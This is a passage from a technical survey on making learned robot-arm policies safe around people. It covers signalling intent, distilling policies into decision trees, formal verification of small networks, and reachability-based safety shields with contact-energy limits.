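Lamps, projections on the bench, tones and vibration can also signal intent. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) surveys such visual, audible and tactile signals, mainly for people who are teaching a robot. In one method from the review, a robot that has learned to pick up a chair leg but not where to put it shows two movements that begin alike and then diverge, so that the teacher can see where the robot is uncertain. A teacher knows the task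 and watches closely, whereas a passer-by has no headset or training and may be looking the other way.

For a learned policy, the harder problem is making the signal accurate. The example arm could accurately light up its goal posture, because the goal is one of its inputs. But the policy chooses only the next target, and nothing in the system represents the route beyond that. An arrow on the bench showing the route would have to be a forecast of the policy's behaviour, and it would be least reliable in unfamiliar situations. Engineers could make the arm commit to a second of movement in advance, but then it would respond more slowly to a hand that appears in the meantime.

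An arrow that wrongly shows where the robot arm will move is worse than no arrow, because people will lean into the space it marks as free. Signals and legible movements can make the arm less surprising and help people work smoothly beside it, but engineers should calculate stopping distances as if the person had noticed nothing.

### From one halt to the next

Approval depends on how the arm will respond when people reach towards it in future, and the halt beside the reaching hand is only one past case. The 9-centimetre counterfactual holds for one posture, one goal and one position of the head. To support a broader claim, the engineer has to turn it into a rule, such as "the arm halts whenever a wrist comes within 15 centimetres", and test that rule in many other scenes, including ones chosen to break it. If the rule holds, the argument for approval rests on those trials, and the explanation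 has saved time by helping the engineer choose what to test.

An explanation can count directly against approval. Suppose a search for counterfactuals finds that the arm would have kept moving if the same hand had approached from the left, and a rerun in simulation confirms a collision. The engineer has then found a dangerous failure, regardless of how the method found it or whether the method is faithful in general.

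An assessor given a folder of explained actions should also ask how the manufacturer selected them. A policy that usually halts but occasionally fails to can still produce fifty halts with sensible explanations. Near misses and cases where the arm should have stopped are more informative, and their explanations are likely to be less tidy.

An explanation of the example arm's policy can cover only the inputs the policy receives, which do not include the position of a person's elbow. If the arm stops short of the fingers while its forearm presses against the person's elbow, the saliency map will still give the wrist the highest score, and the counterfactual will still be about those 9 centimetres.

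## Using a policy that can be read or proved

A decision tree that only imitates the example arm's policy can misstate why the arm halted. Engineers can avoid this problem by installing the tree on the robot instead of the network, so that the tree's questions determine how the arm moves. If they want to keep the network, they can have a computer prove limits on its outputs.

### Turning a network into a tree

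Each path through a tree's yes-or-no questions ends in a leaf, which holds an action. Trial-and-error learning makes many small adjustments to numbers, which suits a network better than a list of questions. Engineers therefore often train a network first and then train a tree to copy it, which they call distillation. Saulières lists 17 works that distil a policy into a tree and 10 that learn a tree directly.

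Recordings of the network at work are not enough to train the tree, because the tree's own mistakes lead it into situations that the network never entered. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, dealt with this in an algorithm called VIPER, which repeats four steps:

1. Run the latest tree (in the first round, the network) and record the states it visits.
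2. Look up what the network would do in each of these states, and add the answers to a growing collection.
3. Draw a training set from the collection, picking a state more often if a wrong action there would cost a lot.
4. Train a new tree on this set.

At the end, the algorithm keeps the best tree from all the rounds. The weight of a state in the third step is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the expected reward if the network stays in control, minus the expected reward if the worst possible action comes first. In the invented example of the reaching hand, halting scored −11.7 and moving on scored −21.6, so that state has a weight of 9.9. If the bench is empty and the arm can go left for −10.0 or right for −10.5, the weight is 0.5. The first state is then about twenty times as likely to enter the training set, and the tree uses more of its questions on situations where mistakes are expensive.

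VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) that played the video game Pong perfectly. An older method without VIPER's weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed that VIPER's trees are not the best possible compromise between size and performance.

Bastani and colleagues also distilled a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. The tree played perfectly in tests. A program then checked it against the exact rules of the game and found that the paddle can swing back and forth and miss if the ball starts near the edge of the screen. The researchers found the faulty part of the tree, added one question at the top, and ran the program again. It proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The proof covers games of any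 length because a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps.

The original network did not fail from that starting position, so distillation had introduced the fault. A manufacturer who tests a network and then installs a tree copied from it has to repeat the tests on the tree.

### How large the trees become

Simplified Pong has five numbers in its state. For the half-cheetah, a standard simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues needed a decision tree with 9,757 nodes. The tree scored 4,014, about 4 percent below the network's 4,189.

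Results from 2026 show a similar spread. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) matched a network's performance with a shallow tree, but the task was to balance an inverted pendulum, and they gave the tree an extra input based on the physics of the problem. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent's policy had 50 inputs. A tree limited to 15 questions in a row had about 1,801 leaves, and one limited to 20 had about 4,201. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes how to cut back such trees and measure the reward after each cut, so that an engineer can see how much performance a shorter tree would lose.

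A readable policy can also be an equation or a short program. An equation for one joint might be "speed = 0.8 × (goal angle − current angle)", and a program could add conditions, loops and memory. Equations move a joint smoothly, whereas a tree with one fixed action per leaf jumps from one action to another at every boundary. Engineers can soften the jumps by putting a small formula in each leaf. Saulières counts only six works on equations and eight on programs, compared with 27 on trees. Bastani and colleagues noted in 2018 that policies written as programs still did worse than neural networks, even at balancing a pole on a cart.

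This is weak evidence about a robot arm that works beside people. The pendulum and the half-cheetah are standard benchmarks that don't involve people, and the half-cheetah policy was already too long for anyone to read through.

### The argument for insisting on readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model and people could use it instead.

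Rudin also disputes that readable models perform worse. In criminal justice, a few rules about age and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts used. Rudin's general reason is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and at least one of them is probably simple. Rudin therefore proposes that nobody use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs as well.

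For robots, the disagreement is mostly about whether that condition holds. Rudin's main examples are single decisions based on a table of facts about a person. A robot arm makes five decisions a second, and each one changes the situation for the next, so small errors can add up. But equal performance may be too strict a condition for a robot near people. The example arm's reward measures only how quickly it reaches its goal. If a readable policy took 4 percent longer but let an engineer confirm that the arm slows down for a seated person, most safety assessors would accept the delay.

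Camera images are a serious obstacle to readable policies because even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and a tree's test on one of them means nothing to a reader. The Pong tree avoided this problem because it received the ball's position and speed instead of the screen. A robot could do the same with a separate network that finds people's wrists in the image and passes their positions to a tree. The tree would be readable, but detecting the wrists would still depend on an opaque network. This division is still useful because engineers can check the reported wrist positions against measured ones, whereas there is usually no single correct movement to check an arm's movement against. Rudin also points to readable networks for images, which classify a picture by comparing parts of it with examples from training.

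A second objection is that a tree with thousands of leaves is opaque too. An engineer who spent one minute on each leaf would need 30 hours for 1,801 leaves and 70 hours for 4,201, and would still have to work out how one action leads to the next. However, any single action in the smaller tree depends on at most 15 questions. After an accident, an investigator can read those in a minute to find out why the arm moved. The tree is much less useful for predicting what the arm will do in all the situations that nobody has tried.

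A computer can go through every leaf, though. Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the state in Pong could change before the 769-node tree chose a different action, and the calculation took under three seconds per state. For a neural network playing the same game, the checking program Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. The main advantage of a large tree may be that a machine can check it easily.

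### Proving a speed limit

Programs that check networks have improved a great deal since 2018. Their basic method works on a network small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose a network with two units sets an arm's speed, in metres per second, from the distance $d$ to the nearest person, in metres:

$$\text{speed} = \mathrm{relu}(2d - 0.2) + \mathrm{relu}(0.5 - d)$$

Here relu replaces negative values with zero. An engineer wants to show that the speed never exceeds 0.65 m/s while the person is between 0.2 and 0.3 metres away. Testing a thousand distances would leave the distances in between unchecked. Interval arithmetic covers the whole range at once by calculating the lowest and highest value that each unit can take, then adding up these bounds.

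| Distance (m) | First unit | Second unit | Speed at most (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.65 |

The first row gives an upper bound of 0.7, which is too high to prove the limit of 0.65. The true maximum is only 0.6. The bound is higher because it uses the largest value of each unit, but the first unit is largest at 0.3 metres and the second at 0.2, and the person can't be at both distances. Splitting the range at 0.25 metres lowers the bound to 0.65, which proves the limit. With $n$ equal pieces the method proves a bound of $0.6 + 0.1/n$, so proving a limit of 0.61 would take ten pieces.

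Better programs track how the units depend on each other. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how a leading program does this by carrying straight-line formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. Both units of the speed controller are above zero everywhere between 0.2 and 0.3 metres, so their sum is $d + 0.3$, and the program finds the exact maximum of 0.6 without splitting anything.

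If a unit's input $z$ can be negative or positive, no single straight line describes the unit. The program then encloses it between two lines. For $z$ between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$,

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{relu}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l},$$

where the program may choose any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The gap between the lines makes the result less precise, and splitting the range narrows it. In practice, the program first searches for an input that breaks the limit. If it finds none, it calculates bounds and keeps splitting the pieces that remain undecided. It may run out of time before it decides them all, in which case the engineer has learned nothing certain about the network.

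### Why the number of pieces explodes

The speed controller has one input, while the example arm has thirty. Halving the range of each of the arm's inputs once divides the input space into $2^{30}$ pieces, or about a billion.

Programs can also split by unit, treating each unit's "on" and "off" states as separate cases. The arm's 192 hidden units could in theory produce $2^{192}$ cases, about $6 \times 10^{57}$. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the resulting search as an exponentially growing tree.

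The worst case is rare because a program splits only where its bounds are too loose, and it can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, found in their first pass that only 7 of the 500 units in one vehicle controller could be either on or off, which leaves at most 128 cases. But a few more inputs can rule out splitting. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) compares methods on a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and 100 hidden units, and leaves out splitting because there are too many combinations.

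A limit on one output of the network doesn't show where a robot's arm will be two seconds later. To work that out, the program has to combine the network with equations for the robot's motion. It calculates every state the robot could be in after one step, then uses that set as the starting point for the next. Any overestimate carries over, so if each step made the set 10 percent too wide, it would be more than a hundred times too wide after 50 steps.

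### The largest policies verified by 2026

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues compared six programs on twelve standard problems of this kind. Their own program, CLIPPER, did best. Four of the twelve properties were false, and CLIPPER proved six of the other eight.

| Problem | Numbers in the state | Hidden units | CLIPPER's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise a cart | 4 | 3 layers of 100 | Proved in 0.7 seconds |
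| Control the orientation of a rigid body | 6 | 3 layers of 64 | Proved in 3.5 seconds |
| Drive a car-like vehicle to a target | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | Proved in 79 seconds |
| Drive a robot past an obstacle | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | Proved in 865 seconds |
| Dock a spacecraft | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | Not proved |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | Not proved |

The quadrotor's network has the same hidden layers as the example arm's, and none of the six programs could prove that it works. The arm's policy has thirty inputs, compared with the quadrotor's twelve, and some of them describe a person. A policy of a few hundred units is therefore small enough to verify if the robot's state is about half a dozen numbers, but the example arm's policy probably can't be verified yet.

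The robot with the obstacle comes closest to the situation at the workbench, but its proof is narrow. The proof assumes that the robot starts at rest, facing a fixed direction, inside a square 0.2 units wide, and that the single obstacle never moves. It covers six seconds and checks the robot's position only every 0.2 seconds, so it doesn't rule out that the robot hits the obstacle between checks.

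Engineers can train a network so that proofs about it are easier. CLIPPER needed 106 seconds instead of 865 for a second version of the obstacle network, which its developers had trained to withstand disturbances. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) penalise a network during training if the set of states it could lead to is large. They report certified sets for systems with up to 72 dimensions, including tests on real hardware. In planning, their method considers a small region around the robot's current state and one planned sequence of actions, which is far easier than covering every state the robot might be in.

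Robots that people are likely to meet run on larger networks. The walking policy of a Unitree G1 humanoid in *SafeGuard ASF* (2026) has layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. *ContractionPPO* (2026) describes certified control of walking robots as unsolved. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit for this kind of proof at hundreds of units and calls direct verification of planners with millions intractable. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) adds that most of the tools assume fairly simple networks, while the best robot policies increasingly use transformers and other designs that the tools can barely handle. A proof of this kind for a vision-language-action model with billions of weights is unlikely any time soon.

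### What the proof is about

A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. The proof for the invented speed controller correctly shows that the speed stays below 0.65 m/s when the person is between 0.2 and 0.3 metres away. But below 0.1 metres the controller's first unit switches off and the speed becomes $0.5 - d$, so the arm dangerously speeds up as the person gets closer, from 0.4 m/s at 0.1 metres to 0.5 m/s at contact. Anyone who read the formula carefully would notice this, which is a good reason to prefer readable policies where they are available.

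Bastani and colleagues found the same problem when balancing a pole on a cart. Their network and their tree both earned a perfect score for keeping the pole up, but a perfect score did not require stability. Neither policy was stable, so the cart and pole would not reliably settle at the target position. Manganaris and colleagues observe that complete and correct specifications become harder to write as systems become harder to model. It is easy to write a formula that requires the tip to stay 10 centimetres from the wrists, but harder to write one that requires the arm not to startle anyone.

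Readable rules and proofs are also about what the robot senses, which may differ from where the person is. In the speed controller, $d$ is the distance a sensor reports. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 5 centimetres, the engineer can widen the range to between 0.15 and 0.35 metres. The maximum speed in that range is exactly 0.65 m/s, so the limit still holds. But if a camera registers a person in a grey overall as part of the wall, the error has no useful bound, and the arm can hit that person while following every rule in its tree.

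Including the camera in the proof is difficult even for a very simple task. Akinwande and colleagues studied a car that uses a network to brake for a stationary obstacle based on camera images. The state is just the car's distance from the obstacle and its speed, and earlier researchers had divided the possible states into 10,000 cells. For 3,868 cells, neither simulation nor proof had settled whether the car stops in time. Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of these, partly with a simple argument about how drag slows the car, leaving 2,752 open. A second network stood in for the camera by generating an image from the distance and four small random numbers. Even a complete proof would therefore cover only images that this network can generate, which might not include those taken through a dirty lens or in low sun.

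A person beside an arm also moves, and there are no exact equations for that as there are for the ball in Pong. The engineer has to assume something, for example that hands never move faster than 2 metres per second, and the proof fails if someone moves faster. (The same assumption is easier to use in a proof about a small program that surrounds the policy.)

Within these limits, a manufacturer with a completed proof can make a stronger claim than any number of tests would support, such as "for every sensor reading in these ranges, this network commands at most 0.65 m/s". An assessor should ask for the exact ranges, the equations of motion, the assumptions about people, and the cases the program left undecided. Engineers often round a network's numbers to make it faster, but the rounded network is a different network and needs its own proof.

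The checking program can also have faults. The annual competition for such programs gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A limit that protects people is worth checking on the same network with a second, independently written program.

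## Checking each movement before the robot makes it

If a safety shield checks each of the example arm's movements before the motors carry it out, engineers can prove some things about those movements, even though nobody can yet prove what the arm's network will do. The shield can override the policy's output, and it works without any information about how the network produced that output.

### A short step and a way to stop

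In Thumm and Althoff's simulation, the policy proposes a new target posture every 200 milliseconds and the shield runs every 4 milliseconds, so it checks the movement towards each target up to 50 times. A check takes about half a millisecond on a laptop and goes as follows:

1. The planner works out the next 4 milliseconds of movement towards the target and adds a braking path, which continues along the same route but brings the arm to a complete stop.
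2. The shield calculates the space that every part of the arm will pass through before it stops.
3. It also calculates all the space that the person's body could occupy during that time, which is the person's reachable set.
4. If the arm and the reachable set never overlap, the arm makes the 4-millisecond movement and the shield keeps the new braking path in reserve. Otherwise, the arm follows the braking path from the last check that succeeded.

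The checks continue while the arm brakes, and the arm resumes its movement as soon as one succeeds. If a person quickly pulls a hand back, the arm may slow down only for a moment.

To keep the calculation fast, the shield encloses each part of the arm and the body in a capsule, which is a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end. Two capsules overlap if the distance between their centre lines is less than the sum of their radii. The capsules around the person grow with time. In simplified form, the radius after $t$ seconds is

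$$r(t) = r_0 + \delta + v\,t,$$

where $r_0$ is the radius of the body part, $\delta$ is the largest possible error in measuring its position and $v$ is the highest speed at which it can move. Thumm and Althoff take $v$ to be 2 metres per second, from a standard on how fast people approach machines.

These numbers determine how close the arm can come to a person. The planner normally limits each joint's acceleration to 2 rad/s², but it brakes at the joint's physical limit of 10 rad/s², so a joint turning at its full speed of 2 rad/s stops in about 0.23 seconds. In that time a hand could move 45 centimetres, and a point on the arm a metre from the joint moves about 22 centimetres. An arm heading straight for a hand must therefore start braking when the hand is still about 70 centimetres away, not counting the thickness of either. At a quarter of that joint speed, the same calculation gives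 less than 20 centimetres, so the arm can work close to a person only if it moves slowly.

Unlike the policy, the shield receives the position of every joint in the person's body, so it can also keep the robot's arm from hitting the person's elbow.

### A proof without the policy

Thumm and Althoff prove by induction that the arm never touches a person while it is moving. They show that the arm has a safe braking path at the start and that each check leaves it with one.

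The arm starts at rest and can stay there. Suppose that at some later check it has a safe braking path. If the new check succeeds, the arm moves on for 4 milliseconds and has a new safe braking path. If the check fails, the arm follows the old path, which is still safe because the calculation that approved it allowed for everything the person could do until the arm stopped. The arm is then at rest again, as it was at the start.

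This argument does not depend on the policy. The guarantee therefore applied during the first 5,000 steps of training, when the arm's targets were random, and it would also apply to a policy that aimed the arm at people's heads.

This is speed and separation monitoring, the safety mode in which a robot stops before a person can touch it. A person can still bump into the stopped arm, which Thumm and Althoff call a safe collision. It is safe in the sense that the arm contributes no energy, but someone who walks into a stationary screwdriver can still get hurt.

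### What the shield did in simulation

Thumm and Althoff trained the arm with and without the shield on two tasks, for 6,000 episodes each. In the first task, the goal posture was random. Without the shield, the arm hit the person in about 20 percent of episodes, or about 1,200 times in one training run. With the shield, the moving arm never collided with the person. Both versions eventually reached about 65 percent of the goals, although the unshielded arm learned slightly faster. About 10 percent of the shielded arm's episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm. In the remaining 25 percent, the arm ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way to the goal.

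In the second task, the shortest path to the goal led through the person. The unshielded arm collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25 percent of episodes later. It never learned to reach the goal. A collision ends the episode, so an unshielded arm rarely gets far enough to learn that a detour leads to the goal. The shielded arm had no such collisions and learned to go around the person.

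The lack of collisions shows that the program works as designed, but it is weak evidence of safety in a real workshop, because the simulator supplied the person's position without error. The success rates are more informative, because they show that the shield didn't make the first task harder in the end and made the second one learnable.

*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that, in a similar task, a shield intervened in 2.5 percent of the policy's steps, and in up to 7.5 percent at the beginning of training. An intervention delays the example arm only slightly, so training does little to teach the policy to keep the arm away from people. The trained policy may move the arm straight toward a hand, with only the shield to brake it. An assessor therefore shouldn't count the policy as a second layer of protection in case the shield fails.

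The same paper tests two remedies. One replaces a risky action with a different one, and the other shifts it to a safer one nearby. On a real robot, both let the arm move away from the space the person could reach, with smoother movements and fewer interventions.

### Contact that is too weak to injure

A robot that must stop before every contact can't take a part from someone's hand. Power and force limiting allows contact that is too weak to injure someone. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents SARA shield, which takes into account whether the arm could trap the person. It lets the arm move much faster than an earlier contact mode of the same shield, which slowed the arm to 5 millimetres per second before any contact (*Human-Robot Gym*, 2023).

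In a constrained contact, the arm traps a body part against something solid, such as a table. In an unconstrained contact, the body part can move away. According to experiments that Thumm and colleagues cite, people can safely withstand up to 20 times as much force in an unconstrained contact. SARA shield therefore sets separate limits on the arm's kinetic energy, which also depend on the body part and the shape of the tool. Some of these limits, in joules, are:

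| Body part | Blunt tool, either kind of contact | Edged tool, constrained | Edged tool, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Lower arm | 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The energy of a blow depends on the arm's speed $v$ and its reflected mass $m$, which is the mass someone would feel when pushing the arm at the point of contact. It changes with the arm's posture and the direction of the push. For one test with a Schunk industrial arm, Thumm and colleagues calculated a reflected mass of 4.261 kilograms. At 0.25 metres per second, the energy is

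$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,m\,v^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 4.261 \cdot 0.25^2 = 0.133 \text{ J}.$$

This is well below the limit of 0.49 joules for a blunt contact with the hand, but above the limit of 0.11 joules for the face and more than six times the limit for trapping a hand under an edge. The example takes its speed from a simple rule in the 2024 draft of the standard ISO 10218-2, which treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. With this arm, the rule is stricter than necessary for a blunt contact with the hand and too lenient for the face.

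The same formula gives the highest permitted speed for each case. With a blunt tool, this arm could touch a hand at 0.48 metres per second and a face at 0.23. With an edged tool, it could touch a hand at 0.42 if the hand is free to move, but at only 0.10 if the hand could get trapped.

The limits come from different kinds of evidence, so comparisons between them can mislead. For an unconstrained contact with a hand, the full list allows 2.0 joules from a wedge but only 0.49 from a blunt tool. The blunt limits come from the draft standard and reflect where pain begins, while the wedge limit comes from experiments on skin injury, so the higher figure does not mean that a wedge is gentler. The experiments used dewclaws as a substitute for human skin, and Thumm and colleagues assume that the two are similar.

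### Telling a push from a squeeze

SARA shield has to decide whether a contact could trap someone before the contact happens. It uses the reachable sets again. If the person's reachable set touches both a part of the arm and a fixed surface, or two parts of the arm, the person might get trapped. This alone would raise the alarm nearly every time someone reached across a table, so the shield rules out trapping in three cases:

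- The gap is wider than the body part. The shield uses measurements that only 5 percent of people exceed, and someone has to inform the system if an unusually large person works beside the robot.
- Every point on that part of the arm is moving away from the surface. Checking only the closest point would not be enough, because another point may be moving towards the surface.
- The arm's construction makes it impossible to trap anything between the two parts.

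If the arm could trap several body parts at once, such as two hands on top of each other, the shield adds up their thicknesses and applies the lowest of their limits. A movement then passes the check if

$$\neg\,\text{contact} \;\lor\; (\text{free} \land E < E_{\text{free}}) \;\lor\; (\neg\,\text{free} \land E < E_{\text{trapped}}),$$

that is, if no contact is possible, or if the energy is below the limit for the kind of contact that is possible. If it fails, the arm follows its last verified braking path, as in the 2022 version.

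To measure how much work a robot gets done under different rules, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people at five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary robot. They then simulated a moving arm among the people in these 30 recordings, and calculated how much of its path it completed compared with an arm without any protection. With a blunt tool, the averages were:

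| Rule | Path completed (percent) |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 metres of the arm's base | 6.8 |
| Never exceed 0.25 metres per second | 38.5 |
| Stop at the last possible moment before contact (the 2022 shield) | 59.2 |
| SARA shield, if it treats every contact as constrained | 82.3 |
| SARA shield | 92.6 |

The recorded people could not react to the moving arm, but a trial on a real robot gave similar results, with 93.7 percent for SARA shield and 55.9 percent for the 2022 method. The difference also matters for safety, because an operator whose robot completes 7 percent of its work will be tempted to switch off the protection.

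Thumm and colleagues also measured how hard the real arm hits. They had it press a certified measuring device against a solid surface with four tool shapes, imitating five body parts, and repeated each combination five times. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. They tested unconstrained contact by having the arm strike a pendulum and calculating the pendulum's energy from how high it swung. They used six weights and five energy limits, leaving out the heaviest weight at the highest limit to protect the arm. The pendulum's energy always stayed below the limit.

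The pendulum test can understate the robot arm's own energy, because a pendulum takes up all of that energy only if their masses match and the collision is perfectly elastic. The lightest pendulum, at 1.132 kilograms, would take up about two thirds. The test does show that the energy passed on to an object about as heavy as a human arm stays within the limit. In the tests of trapping, the researchers entered the person's position by hand, so those results cover the robot arm and its energy calculation but not the tracking of people.

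The energy limits cover only the first half-second of a contact. If the arm keeps pressing on a trapped hand after that, another mechanism has to release the hand. In the tests, a force sensor at the tool triggered a reaction within 100 milliseconds, but a sensor there would not detect a hand trapped under the arm's elbow.

### Other ways to restrain a policy

Many engineers first try to make the policy itself safe by adding a penalty to the reward. Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* that penalties can make a policy prefer safe actions but can't guarantee them, during or after training. A heavy collision penalty didn't help Thumm and Althoff's unshielded arm, and neither did letting it choose a new action 50 or 250 times per second.

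With constrained optimisation, engineers no longer have to guess the right penalty. They set a limit $d$ on the expected total of some cost $c$, such as collisions, and training tries to solve

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

A common method subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and raises the weight whenever the policy exceeds the limit. But the limit applies to the average cost, so a policy can respect it and still hit somebody. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a policy trained this way to work beside a simulated person never learned to perform well with fewer interventions, even after the researchers searched exhaustively for suitable settings.

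Projection corrects each action as it comes. A program looks for the safe action closest to the one that the policy proposed:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u \,\in\, \mathcal{U}_{\text{safe}}} \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2$$

The arm can then steer around an obstacle instead of stopping, as it would with a shield that only brakes. According to *X-Safe* (2026), projection is the dominant approach for robots whose actions vary continuously. Thumm and Althoff see two weaknesses in an earlier version for robot arms. That version is correct only if the program finds an exact solution in time, and it requires engineers to express a person's unpredictable movements as a formula the program can use.

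Control barrier functions are a popular way to define the safe actions. Engineers choose a function $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and require that

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha\,h,$$

so that $h$ may fall only slowly when it is small. Suppose $h$ is the distance to a hand minus 10 centimetres and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. The arm may then approach at 1 metre per second from 60 centimetres away, at 0.2 metres per second from 20 centimetres, and not at all from 10. If the hand comes closer than that, the arm has to back away. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes this method as fast and minimally invasive, and lists several recent uses with vision-language-action models.

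However, backing away can disrupt the policy. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion policies, which learn from human demonstrations and produce a sequence of movements by gradually refining random noise. The demonstrations are recorded without a safety filter, so if a filter pushes the robot off its path, the policy ends up in situations its training didn't cover. Their filter turns the whole sequence into a path and only slows the arm down along it. They also leave the arm's speed out of the policy's inputs, so that slowing down doesn't create an unfamiliar situation.

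Römer and colleagues tested their filter on a real arm that had to sort red blocks into a box while a person took green ones. The arm succeeded in 80 percent of trials with their filter and in 43 percent with a control barrier function. Across their three tasks with people, which also included taking blocks from a hand and putting a fork into the mouth of a printed face, the filter barely changed the average success rate (80 percent with it and 79 without). The unfiltered policies broke the safety limits 56 percent of the time and at least once in every trial. Because the filter can only slow the arm down, the arm will wait forever if someone leaves a box in its path. Römer and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

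The example arm doesn't have quite the same problem with interventions, because its shield was active during training. Adding a shield to a finished policy could harm its performance more, so engineers should repeat their performance tests with the shield on.

Most of these methods require a mathematical model of the robot, but the one developed by Selim and colleagues does not. They send random commands to the robot in an empty space, record 500 steps of its response, and use this data to calculate a region large enough to contain everywhere it could go. If the region touches an obstacle, the program adjusts the planned actions until the region is clear. If that fails, the robot performs a safe manoeuvre such as braking. In simulation, a small wheeled robot crashed in 48 percent of episodes without this check, and a drone crashed in 59 percent. With the check, neither crashed, and both reached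 their goals more often.

Their proof is by induction, like Thumm and Althoff's, but it relies on an estimate of how abruptly the robot's response can change. The researchers found by experiment that 500 steps were enough and left a formal analysis for later. Their layer also assumes that obstacles stay still and that the robot senses them all instantly, so it isn't ready for use around people.

### Does a shield make opacity harmless?

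If a shield guarantees that no movement can injure anyone, it may no longer matter why the policy chose to swing left. For collisions, this is true as long as the assumptions of the induction proof hold. Those assumptions are about people, sensors and brakes, which engineers can measure far more easily than they can interpret a network.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the shield receives people's positions to within a fixed error and delay. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system in their experiments, but customers in a shop won't wear the markers such a system needs. If engineers overlook a delay of 100 milliseconds, a hand moving at 2 metres per second can be 20 centimetres from the position the shield uses. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that excessive delays in perception can invalidate a safety guarantee.

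Cheaper sensors make larger errors, but these don't always make the robot dangerous. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) describes an earlier study that used a single ordinary camera to detect whether a person was within 50 centimetres. The system missed no dangerous moments, but it signalled an unnecessary stop in 65 percent of video frames. The study had only one participant, and the researchers calibrated the system on the same frames they used to test it, so its record of no missed dangers isn't strong evidence of safety.

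*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) connects cameras to SARA shield. It replaces the worst-case reachable set with one based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a network's past predictions with what happened and chooses a margin wide enough to cover a given share of the errors. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026), which uses the same method for a different filter, explains that such a guarantee is statistical and may not hold if the robot's actions change how people behave. For example, a child who has discovered that waving makes the arm stop will move differently from the adults in the recordings used to set the margin.

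Cameras also reintroduce opacity, because finding people in the images takes a learned detector. If the detector mistakes a person for part of the wall, a shield will fail to protect that person, and so will a readable policy.

The assumed maximum speed of a person can also be wrong. The SARA shield paper sets it at 1.6 metres per second instead of 2, citing the same standard, and someone who stumbles or snatches at a falling part can exceed both speeds. SARA shield also assumes that people don't actively move into a harmful contact, so its energy limits don't cover someone who swings a hand into a slowly moving blade.

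The proof also holds only if a stopped robot is safe. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that before stopping, a legged robot must reach a state in which it can do so safely. The shield must also keep working when the policy's computer fails, but *Physical AI* notes that power problems can affect components that are otherwise isolated from each other.

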